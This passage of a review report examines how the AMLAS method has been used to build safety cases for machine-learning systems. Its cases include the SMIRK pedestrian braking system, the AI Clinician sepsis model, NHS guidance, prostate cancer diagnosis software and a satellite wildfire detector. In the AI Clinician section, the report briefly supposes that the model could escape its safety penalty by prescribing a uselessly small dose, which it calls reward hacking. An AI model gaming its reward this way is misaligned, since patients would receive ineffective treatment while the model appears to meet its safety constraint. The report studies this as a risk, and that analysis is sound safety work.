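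AMLAS gives little guidance on keeping the safety argument itself up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) notes that AMLAS does not discuss automated support for maintaining a safety case after the system or its requirements change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) treats assurance as work done at design time, at run time and as the system evolves. AMLAS covers the design-time work in far more detail than the rest. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance, and list as an open question how monitoring can keep the requirements and verification evidence valid through life.

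A team also has to decide who receives the pictures on which the component fails in service. The developers want them for training, but the verification team needs some that the developers have not seen. The two groups could divide the pictures by junction, so that all the pictures from any one junction go to the same group.

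## Automotive: the SMIRK pedestrian emergency braking system

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a complete AMLAS safety case for its machine learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They came from RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, Lund University and four Swedish companies, and believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent it. York's researchers gave the team a workshop on the method.

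The team published its code, test reports and argument, so outsiders can check the claims against the test results. The whole project took place in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. RISE, which maintains the code, forbids anyone to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a single forward-facing camera, and it works in five steps:

1. The radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit them.
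2. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, a guard checks whether the object resembles the training pictures.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

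The guard, which the team calls a safety cage, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Because it learned from the training pictures, it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. The guard rejects an object if the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures exceeds 0.004, and it keeps rejecting that object in all later images. The team switched the guard off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell people from cylinders at that range.

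The operating environment is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### Combining AMLAS with ISO 21448

AMLAS does not cover the hazard analysis of the whole car. For that, the team used ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality). It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, an undamaged camera and a correctly running network may still fail to recognise a child. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor.

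Under SOTIF, engineers write requirements, analyse the risks and change the design if a risk is unacceptable. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. The SMIRK team built a prototype, held a hazard workshop with all partner organisations and wrote the system requirements, which became AMLAS artefact [A]. Each later round of development followed both processes. SOTIF covered the sensors, software and brakes as a system, while AMLAS covered the evidence about the machine learning components.

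This division is sensible because the SOTIF analysis supports the AMLAS assumption that the allocated requirements are correct. Two gaps remain. RISE assumes that the surrounding development complies with ISO 26262 and does not assure the external tools it uses. The tests did little to find unknown scenarios beyond varying the planned ones by up to 10%, and the team left automated searches for dangerous scenarios to future work.

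### From a missed pedestrian to numerical limits

The workshop identified two hazards. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. In the second, which the team calls ghost braking, SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. The team followed the first hazard through the safety case like this:

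| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System safety requirement [A] | SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| ML safety requirement [H] | The component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds |
| Performance limits [H] | At least 93% accuracy within 80 metres; at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres; no more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences |
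| Robustness [H] | The component shall work for any upright pose, size and appearance, throughout the operating environment |
| Data requirements [L] | The pictures shall include every type of pedestrian in the environment, at distances of 10 to 100 metres, from all angles and partly out of view |
| Evidence [Z] and [FF] | Results on the verification data and in simulated driving |
| Claim | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment |

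The component must also place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second. To limit ghost braking, it must make no more than 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres.

The 80-metre distance fits the design, since a car at 70 km/h travels about 78 metres in four seconds. The 93% figure has a weaker basis. The team took it from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility study and in the braking tests. Those checks may show that SMIRK works at that level, but the limit is still not derived from an acceptable risk of hitting someone.

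The team's allocated requirements, [E], describe the two hazards but set no testable requirement. In the deployment argument, the team then claims that the installed component meets the ML safety requirements, whereas AMLAS requires showing that it meets the allocated ones. The argument therefore gives much less protection against mistakes in translating the allocated requirements into ML safety requirements.

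### Eight pedestrians and five shapes

The simulator's catalogue provides eight human figures: three men and three women in different clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios that vary its speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios show grey spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road.

The team assigned each figure and each shape to only one data set:

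| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men and a woman | Cylinder | 27,843 in the validation part |
| Internal test | A man and a woman | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| Verification | A woman, the boy and the construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

This separation is strict, but the 208,884 verification images show only three people against nearly identical scenery, so the test covers little variety for its size.

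The separation also creates a problem for the data argument. The data as a whole include every type of pedestrian, but the development data contain no children or construction workers. AMLAS applies its claim about data requirements to all three data sets, so the development data do not satisfy the completeness requirement on their own.

The team compared the mix of human figures with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men make up 50% of the figures, compared with 57% of pedestrians killed, and women make up 37.5%, compared with 31%. The team raised the share of women to reduce possible bias. With so few figures, nobody can separate the effect of sex from that of clothing.

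### No version met every limit

Developers trained the detector from random weights and set its confidence threshold at 0.448, to keep false detections within 0.1% on the validation data. Engineers from Infotiv, who had not worked on the model, then led the verification. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
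| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone makes too many false detections. Adding the guard solves that problem but causes repeated misses in too many sequences. The written requirement allows repeated misses in only 1% of sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%, so Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. They do not explain the difference. On the internal test data, the detector with the guard met all four limits, with repeated misses in 0.24% of sequences.

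The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. The team divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Among images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9%, and the detector with the guard did so in 98.0%. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, too small to be a problem.

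False detections are a more serious weakness than the rates in the table suggest. Those rates look small because the team divided by all the images, about 97% of which show a pedestrian. Subtracting the pedestrian subgroups from the published totals leaves 1,000 verification images from the shape scenarios, in which the detector alone made 456 false detections. On the internal test data, it made 688 in 1,000. The detector had seen only cylinders as counterexamples in training, and it often mistook other shapes for people.

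Protection against ghost braking therefore depends almost entirely on the guard. It rejected every shape in both data sets, but the shapes were plain grey solids. The tests included no animals, road signs or bushes.

### Who the guard rejects

The guard also rejected 2,762 correct detections of real pedestrians, all within 50 metres of the car. They were very unevenly spread:

| Figure | Correct detections by the detector alone | Rejected by the guard | Share rejected |
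|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |
| Boy | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |

The paper reports the construction worker's results as those of "males", since he is the only man in the verification data. His clothing probably explains them, because the guard was trained on two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. Road workers are also among the people drivers are most likely to meet on the carriageway. The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children and pedestrians at the edge of the picture but does not mention him.

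This is made worse because a rejected object stays rejected. If the guard rejects the worker in the first image, SMIRK will not brake for him at all. Below 45 km/h, a car four seconds away from a stationary person is less than 50 metres from them, and the guard made all these errors within that distance. Under the safety case, leaving the driver in control is an acceptable response to a rejection. That is reasonable if the object is a traffic cone, but a driver who has not noticed the worker needs the emergency brake.

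*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a study of SMIRK at the planning stage, described a guard that would prompt the driver to take over when it rejected an image. A warning would help, although four seconds leaves little time to react.

Two other subgroups had noticeably lower scores. The detector with the guard found 99.4% of the images of the boy within 80 metres but only 76% beyond that distance, where the requirements no longer apply. It also found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The team calls these pedestrians "occluded", although the data includes nobody hidden behind an object such as a bush or a parked car. The 22% miss rate is well above the 7% limit, and the robustness requirement covers every situation in the operating environment, so SMIRK only partly met that requirement.

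### Braking in the simulator

For the integration tests, the team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations of features, and 13 with shapes from 324, aiming to include every pair of values, such as a child with a fast car. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a shape. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% and reported that they passed too. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, and the requirement allows 100.

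Both collisions counted as passes, because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid hitting the pedestrian. In the first, a pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the second, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99. The team says that SMIRK braked but barely reduced the speed. That is surprising, since the car had about a second before impact, and in the first collision it lost almost 8 metres per second within 15 metres. The brakes may have responded late, which would be worth recording in the error log.

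The 25 scenarios also cannot cover every combination of appearance and walking direction. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario tests one, so at least five pairs are untested. The team may have removed pairs that could not lead to a collision. But a person walking straight towards the car can be hit whatever they are wearing, and only the scenario that ended at 15.99 metres per second tests that direction.

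The shape scenarios have a similar gap. The test plan includes objects that stand still and objects that start on the road, but the 13 published scenarios include neither. The team did not test a cone standing in the lane, which is an obvious possible trigger for ghost braking.

Four scenarios feature the construction worker, and SMIRK braked for him each time. If the guard rejected him in the first image 3.8% of the time, SMIRK would still pass all four tests about 86% of the time. The driving tests were therefore too few to reveal a problem that is clear in the image results.

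### Handling the 34 artefacts

The team followed the 2021 version of AMLAS and listed all 34 artefacts in one table, showing where to find each. Most are sections of the paper, but the model is in the code repository, and AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, holds the three data sets. Readers can trace changes to the documents through the repository's history.

Two artefacts came from formal inspections, in which reviewers read a document separately, met to compare the problems they had found and later checked the corrections. The inspection of the requirements produced the validation results, [J], and led the team to add the robustness requirements on pedestrians' size and appearance. The inspection of the data specification produced the justification report, [M].

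The team also adapted the patterns. Its requirements argument includes a separate claim that the component rejects unfamiliar inputs, supported by the design of the guard. The test results would have been better evidence, because a design shows only what the engineers intended.

The completed arguments give little reasoning about why their evidence is sufficient. For each stage, the team shows a diagram and lists the artefacts that fill it. The list for the verification argument omits the verification results, although the diagram includes them. This is a small error, but it shows how easily a team can lose track of cross-references it maintains by hand.

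### What the team thought of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues judge AMLAS and SOTIF to be compatible and complementary. They could also introduce both after building a prototype and still use what they had learned from it, which matters to companies that rarely start from scratch. Their main reservation is that both give only high-level guidance, so each team has to work out the details. The safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road.

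They do not report the hours they spent on each stage, but they describe several sources of effort:

- **Measurements.** The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what its test scores meant. If the detector draws a badly fitting box around a real pedestrian, the result counts as a false positive, even though braking would be right. The team recommends internal training on this.
- **Counterexamples.** Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there. The team found no clear way to specify which objects other than pedestrians the data should include, and leaves this as an open question.
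- **Choosing a model.** YOLO's software ranks models mostly by how tightly their boxes fit. The team replaced this with average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is easier to explain to an assessor.
- **Designing the guard.** Given the whole image, the guard noticed nightfall and heavy fog but not a small unfamiliar object. The team tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object before one worked well enough.
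- **Publication.** The companies were reluctant to accept any liability, and no partner offered to host the data for the long term.

Most of these difficulties come from object detection, simulation and collaboration, and would have arisen under any assurance method. The team's experience shows that outsiders can follow AMLAS from beginning to end. But the team did not build a second case with another method, so it could not compare AMLAS with the alternatives on hazards found or cost.

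The evidence is also only partly independent. Semcon led the development of the model with help from RISE. Infotiv led the verification, but the three people who decided that the main braking tests had passed came from Semcon and RISE. The team also removed most of the record of which partner did what, to ease the companies' concerns about liability, so readers cannot check in detail how separate development and verification were.

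AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* page offers the images only to the organisation's partners, although the data is described as "open". Others can regenerate the images with the published scripts if they have the simulator.

Using a simulator weakens the safety case for SMIRK less than it would for a real car, because the claim covers only a simulated car. AMLAS requires developers to consider whether the test platform represents the platform on which the component will operate, and here they are the same. A carmaker that reused the argument would need new evidence that its test platform represents a real car. Borg and colleagues expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They also warn about the simulated radar, which gives all pedestrians one signature and all shapes another, much simpler one, so real objects may be harder to tell apart.

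### Later work on roads and railways

The University of York lists SMIRK among its example uses of AMLAS. In *SMIRK*, a companion paper about the software, Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer the system to other researchers as a platform for studying testing and requirements. *PCICF* (2025) builds on SMIRK's data but not its safety argument. It notes that single pedestrians do not represent a city junction, and adds groups of up to three people to help software recognise different kinds of crossing. A safety case for such scenes would need new evidence, because SMIRK's data requirements allow only one pedestrian in each image.

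The lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues is a more recent automotive application, but it covers only the step from hazards to ML safety requirements.

The German project safe.trAIn used part of AMLAS for a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), an early paper from the project, found no safety standard that described how to develop or assure such a system. The project therefore took its overall engineering and safety process from the railway standard EN 50126, and used AMLAS and a general machine learning standard as the basis for its work on data and models.

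Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report the results for Siemens. They consider AMLAS generic because it does not start from the particular weaknesses of AI. They call the SMIRK argument huge and say it is unclear whether it is complete or detailed enough. The gaps in SMIRK's scenarios and error log support that criticism.

Zeller and Schnitzer's remedy is a list of known concerns, such as inaccurate labels, poor robustness and unrepresentative data. Engineers break each concern into goals for their own system, set a requirement they can check, and assign it to a stage of development. Reviewers can then compare an argument with the list, and a check for unrepresentative data might have drawn attention to the construction worker. But Zeller and Schnitzer accept that no list is complete and that experts still have to choose many of the thresholds.

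The train project produced and assessed an example safety case for a limited set of functions, but could not show that it had dealt with every concern. Unresolved concerns included the gap between synthetic and real data and the model's reliability in rare cases. The project did not address uncertainty in the model's outputs. A real train cannot avoid the gap between synthetic and real data, because it operates outside the simulator that produced the data.

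Other automotive researchers want AMLAS to cover more. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on development, relies on manual work and has little tool support. York's drawing tool provides some of that support, but SMIRK's cross-referencing errors suggest that the complaint about manual work is fair. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) surveys assurance methods, including AMLAS, and finds that existing approaches are hard to apply to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into driving commands. SMIRK's detector only has to decide whether an object is a pedestrian, so its requirements were much easier to write than those for a model that drives the whole car.

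## Healthcare: the AI Clinician, prostate cancer diagnosis and NHS guidance

The SMIRK team could state its system's task in one sentence: brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Healthcare tasks are rarely this well defined. Doctors disagree about the right dose of a drug, a reading that is dangerous for one patient may be acceptable for another, and a clinician usually decides whether to act on the software's output.

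York researchers have taken part in three attempts to assure machine learning in healthcare: a study of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a review of AMLAS for the English NHS, and a safety case for software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. In all three, much of the difficulty was in defining the system and its hazards, because clinicians and their routines are part of the system.

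### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives a hospital death rate of more than 40% for septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone are not enough. Too much of either treatment can cause harm, and doctors have not agreed on the best balance.

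Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system divides a patient's record into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states, and recommends doses for that state. In training, the reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

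Festor, Jia and colleagues applied the principles of AMLAS to this model in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and published research to define four unsafe scenarios, which cover giving too little or too much of each treatment. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

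| Scenario | The patient | The unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressors and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluids | 356 of 661 (54%) |
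| D | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The team turned the scenarios into a constraint on training by subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of them. They found the figure by trial and error, as the penalty it took to change the model's recommendations. They then retrained the model and counted unsafe decisions in the same records:

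| Who chose the dose | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Reduction from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | – |
| Original model | 20,079 | 6.6% |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 11.9% |

Before retraining, the model made fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. Retraining removed another 1,150 unsafe decisions, or 5.7% of the original model's total.

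The clinicians' total is uncertain because their counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published figure. The round difference suggests an arithmetic error, though some decisions may fall into two scenarios. With the higher total, the retrained model's reduction would be about 16%. The significance tests also treat every decision as independent, but many decisions must concern the same patients because the whole database covers only about 60,000 admissions. The differences are therefore less certain than the tests suggest.

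Nearly 19,000 unsafe recommendations remain because the penalty discourages unsafe decisions but doesn't forbid them. Grouping patients into 750 states may also contribute. If patients with blood pressures of 54 and 58 fall into the same state, they receive the same recommendation, so the model cannot follow a rule that separates them at 55. A few lines of conventional software could check each recommendation against the four rules and block any that match.

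The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that this may correct some cases of untreated low blood pressure. But even a tiny dose takes a decision out of scenario A, so the model could avoid the penalty with a dose too low to help the patient. AMLAS-RL, which came later, includes a check for this kind of reward hacking.

The definition of "unsafe" is also questionable, because clinicians in teaching hospitals are unlikely to have made a dangerous mistake in more than half the cases of very low blood pressure. The team found that these decisions were more common among patients who were less ill, whose doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low reading. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data too. In scenario B, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, so the "unsafe" dose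 could be the right one. The team could not separate these cases from mistakes because the database does not record doctors' reasons.

Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining did not harm the model's performance. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Some of that fall is inevitable because the new reward includes penalties that the old one did not. But all these values are estimates of what would have happened if patients had received different doses, and the study did not measure whether their health would have improved.

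The 12% reduction is a finding about the retrained model. The study also shows that starting from clinical hazards can lead developers to change how they train a model, but it doesn't show that AMLAS did this better than another method would have. The team compared the model with clinicians instead of setting a maximum rate of unsafe recommendations, so there was no threshold for the model to pass or fail. The study also left out data management and deployment tests. Paterson and colleagues report that Stages 1 and 2 were the main challenge, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to decide which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

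### The NHS review

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked whether AMLAS suited companies that make healthcare software. The reviewers came from NHS Digital, the University of York and two companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator. They questioned two manufacturers, whom they did not name, in three one-hour online workshops each:

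- **Manufacturer A** makes software that reads mammograms and advises whether to recall a patient. It is meant to replace one of the two people who normally read each image.
- **Manufacturer B** predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care. Its own staff then coach those patients to manage their health.

The reviewers examined the manufacturers' working practices stage by stage, rather than finished safety cases. Both manufacturers already produced much of the information that AMLAS requires about the system and its setting, though not always as separate documents. Both tested their models on data held back from training, and both said they could complete Stage 1.

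AMLAS would mainly add an explicit link from hazards to requirements on the model. Both companies judged safety mostly by performance scores. Manufacturer B, for example, wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases among extreme events such as deaths. Its AUC target is a single score for all patients, so a model could meet it while performing badly for one group of patients. Neither company set safety requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of its data, or used a model development log as part of its safety work.

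Several parts of AMLAS did not fit healthcare well:

- **Clinicians.** AMLAS mentions experts in general but does not specify where clinicians should take part.
- **Explainability and fairness.** Teams can add requirements for these, but AMLAS prescribes only performance and robustness. Manufacturer B wanted a check on how the model treats disadvantaged groups.
- **Deployment.** AMLAS places most of the responsibility on the developer, while a hospital that installs the software shares it in practice.
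- **Monitoring and updates.** The reviewers found Stage 6 too brief on both and suggested additional stages.
- **Workload.** The manufacturers wanted software to complete most of the logs. Manufacturer B also expected difficulty in finding enough extra data for independent verification.

Manufacturer A runs the current model at each new screening site and adjusts it to the site's data if the results are poor. Data used for the adjustment cannot then serve as independent evidence, so under AMLAS the company would need further data from that site.

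Laher and colleagues conclude that AMLAS is suitable for healthcare if it comes with extra guidance. Their workshops show only that two manufacturers found the method understandable and thought they could follow it. Neither manufacturer wrote an AMLAS safety case for the review, so the review contains no evidence about the resources needed to write one or whether either product is safe.

### The NHS supplementary guidance

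The NHS project that carried out the review also led to *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited on 2 February 2023. Paterson and colleagues still cited the official NHS page for it in 2025. Manufacturers are meant to read it alongside AMLAS, and it leaves AMLAS itself unchanged. It has five themes, whose advice falls across the stages like this:

| Stage | What the guidance adds |
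|---|---|
| 1 | Clinicians help to identify hazards and describe the clinical pathway, the series of steps through which patients receive care. The component description [D] states the intended use and its limits. |
| 2 | The team justifies each performance measure in clinical terms. It adds requirements for data drift and, where needed, for qualities such as explainability. |
| 3 | Clinicians help to judge the data, and the team looks for bias under all four data properties. |
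| 4 | The intended use and limits also accompany the selected model [V]. |
| 5 | Nothing specific. |
| 6 | The manufacturer and the healthcare organisation divide responsibility for integration, monitoring and changes. Clinicians help to write realistic scenarios and judge the results. |

Data drift is a change in the inputs after training, for example when a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients. The advice on bias includes a useful warning that old records may be biased even if they come from the right hospital, because equipment, staff and patients change over time.

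The gap at Stage 5 matters because manufacturer B had asked for verification of fairness. Careful data collection does not show that the trained model works equally well for each group. A team can close the gap by writing a limit for each group into the ML safety requirements [H], because it must then verify that the model meets them.

The guidance's references for Stage 6 also do not match the 2025 version of AMLAS, because they follow the numbering that Hawkins and colleagues used in 2021. The guidance recommends that clinicians take part in Activity 16 and help with artefact [EE], but both now concern the deployment platform, so a clinician who followed these references would review computer hardware. It places monitoring under claim G6.3, which now concerns integration tests, and model changes under G6.8, which no longer exists.

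### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Two English standards for health software already require a clinical safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy and use the software. The supplementary guidance mentions neither standard, but Laher and colleagues consider an AMLAS safety case compatible with both.

A manufacturer could use its AMLAS argument as the part of its DCB0129 case that deals with the trained model. The hospital would still need its own DCB0160 case to cover local staff, software and working practices. Completing AMLAS would not establish compliance with either standard. Manufacturer A already prepares a DCB0129 case and instructs healthcare organisations to complete DCB0160.

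The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address newer technologies such as AI. Its consultation paper calls the standards mandatory, although the present legal duty is only to "have regard to" them. Changes in the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 provide powers to impose a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers. Future revisions of the standards are likely to use those powers.

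The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page. One of its 41 questions was whether the guidance on applying the standards should cover AI. The questionnaire does not mention AMLAS, so it gives manufacturers no indication that a future standard will require it.

### Prostate cancer diagnosis

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) studied the Paige Prostate Suite, which three NHS trusts were using in a trial. A pathologist makes the diagnosis with help from the software, which analyses digital images of tissue samples. If it finds signs of cancer on a slide, it marks the most suspicious point, shows a map that fades out the tissue it classifies as benign, and suggests a grade for the tumour.

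Paterson and colleagues describe this as an application of AMLAS in which problems during deployment made the team reconsider the hazard analysis behind Stage 1. In their example, the software correctly identifies a slide as cancerous but produces a map that leaves out part of the tumour. In their account of the project, Jia and colleagues mention AMLAS only as related work on development. They followed their own method of mapping the clinical workflow, identifying hazards, rating the risks and building a safety case.

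They identified the incomplete map by analysis and do not report an incident in which it harmed a patient. For each output, they considered what would happen if it was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. The developers' hazard log already included a general entry for false measurement or grading of cancer. But the map was a new feature of the UK and European version, absent from the version approved in the United States, and it could be wrong in three specific ways. The team rated the eight hazards as follows:

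| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Compared with the developers' log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged |
| It reports cancer on a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged |
| It marks a benign point on a cancerous slide | Low | Negligible | Minor | Reduced |
| The map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor | More specific |
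| The map includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More specific |
| The map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More specific |
| The grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More specific |
| The result is late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

In an AMLAS safety case, the incomplete map would reopen Stage 1 in these steps:

1. Engineers add the map to the component description [D].
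2. The hazard analysis considers what an incomplete map could lead to. The software calculates the length of a tumour from the map, so the tumour would seem smaller than it is. Doctors use its size when they consider monitoring a patient instead of treating him.
3. If the risk is too high, the team adds an allocated requirement [E], such as a minimum share of the tumour that the map must show.
4. The team translates this into an ML safety requirement and collects data to test it.

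The last step, testing the map, could be expensive because pathologists would need to outline the tumours on a set of slides. The developers had avoided the need for outlines in training by telling the detection model only whether each slide contained cancer. Jia and colleagues rated the risk as minor and stopped after the second step.

The team's ratings depend heavily on judgement, because it had no figures for how often each hazard occurred. The developers designed the software to avoid missing cancer, at the expense of more false alarms, and one of the published patient cases includes a false alarm. If the team had rated the probability of false alarms as medium instead of low, the risk would have been "major" on its own risk matrix, a level defined as unacceptable without mitigation.

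The clearest example of a hazard created by deployment came from a hospital that did not want the software to have direct access to patients' identities. Its computer systems removed the identities before sending the slides and matched the results to the patients afterwards. The matching could attach a result to the wrong patient, a problem the developers could not have found by testing the model more thoroughly. The hospital's IT specialists introduced a unique link for each patient to prevent mismatches. The other two trusts connected the software differently, one of them through daily uploads of images, so their risks would differ.

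The published safety argument is still an outline. Its main claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks, but none of the five claims at the bottom of the argument has evidence yet. In July 2026, the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the results of the trial. These results are evidence about the software in those hospitals, but they don't show whether the safety case or AMLAS made the software safer.

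### Clinicians as a safeguard

The controls for seven of the eight hazards include an instruction that the pathologist should make the final decision. In an earlier study of a version without a tissue map, however, one pathologist correctly identified a slide as cancerous, then changed the answer to benign after looking at the software's output. The software had also classified the slide as cancerous, but it had marked a point in benign tissue. Jia and colleagues now rate the severity of this hazard as negligible, partly because the map gives pathologists a fuller view. But the map comes from the same model as the software's other output, so the same slide may cause errors in both.

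In an invented example, the software misses 2% of cancerous slides and a pathologist working alone misses 5%. If the pathologist is just as careful when the software finds nothing, both will miss the cancer on 0.1% of cancerous slides. If false reassurance raises the pathologist's miss rate to 20% on the slides the software missed, both will miss the cancer on 0.4%, even though the model has not changed. Jia and colleagues did not measure how pathologists respond to the software, but they warn that people may trust it more over time and check less carefully.

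This makes it hard to decide where the system ends. For manufacturer B, the system includes the staff who coach the patients, because a prediction can't prevent anything by itself. For the AI Clinician, it includes a doctor who may know why a patient needs an unusual dose. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that healthcare rarely has defined boundaries between systems, services and pathways. AMLAS cannot set those boundaries, so a team has to agree on them with the clinicians who will use the software before applying it.

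Jia and colleagues propose a second stage of regulatory approval that would examine how a particular hospital uses a product. They also recommend regularly comparing the pathologists' diagnoses with the software's. The Paige software hides its prediction until the pathologist clicks a button. If the hospital recorded the pathologist's opinion before that click as well as the final diagnosis, it could measure how often the software corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

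## Space and industry: the satellite wildfire alert system and other uses

Apart from SMIRK's, the fullest published AMLAS safety case is for a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the fire service. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first fully developed safety case for a machine learning component, although Borg and colleagues had published one for SMIRK in 2022.

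Two of the four authors, Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi, also co-wrote the 2021 AMLAS guidance. The other two work for Craft Prospect, a Glasgow company. The University of York's *Assuring autonomy in space* page lists one of them, Murray Ireland, as the project's principal investigator. A York programme funded the work, so the case shows how the designers of AMLAS intend people to use it and is not an independent test.

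### Detecting fires in orbit

The design uses eight CubeSats, small satellites of a standard size, which orbit at 450 kilometres and carry visible and infrared cameras. A neural network on each satellite marks the pixels that show fire. The satellite then sends the location and time to a ground station, which passes the alert to the fire service. The team considered Oregon as the first area of use.

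A CubeSat has little power and can send only a limited amount of data. Each picture is 20.4 megabytes, so a satellite can send about 30 during an eight-minute pass over the ground station, whereas it can send 30 text alerts in 0.12 seconds. NASA's existing fire service, FIRMS, can take up to 51 hours to report a fire, because its satellites can take two days to return to a place and the report takes another three hours.

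The on-board computer has to process a 2,100 by 1,575 pixel frame every five seconds. The network takes tiles of 48 by 48 pixels, so it must process about 290 tiles a second. This is demanding for a small satellite, but the safety requirements set no limit on processing time and the published results include no measurements of it.

### A limit of 52 false alerts a month

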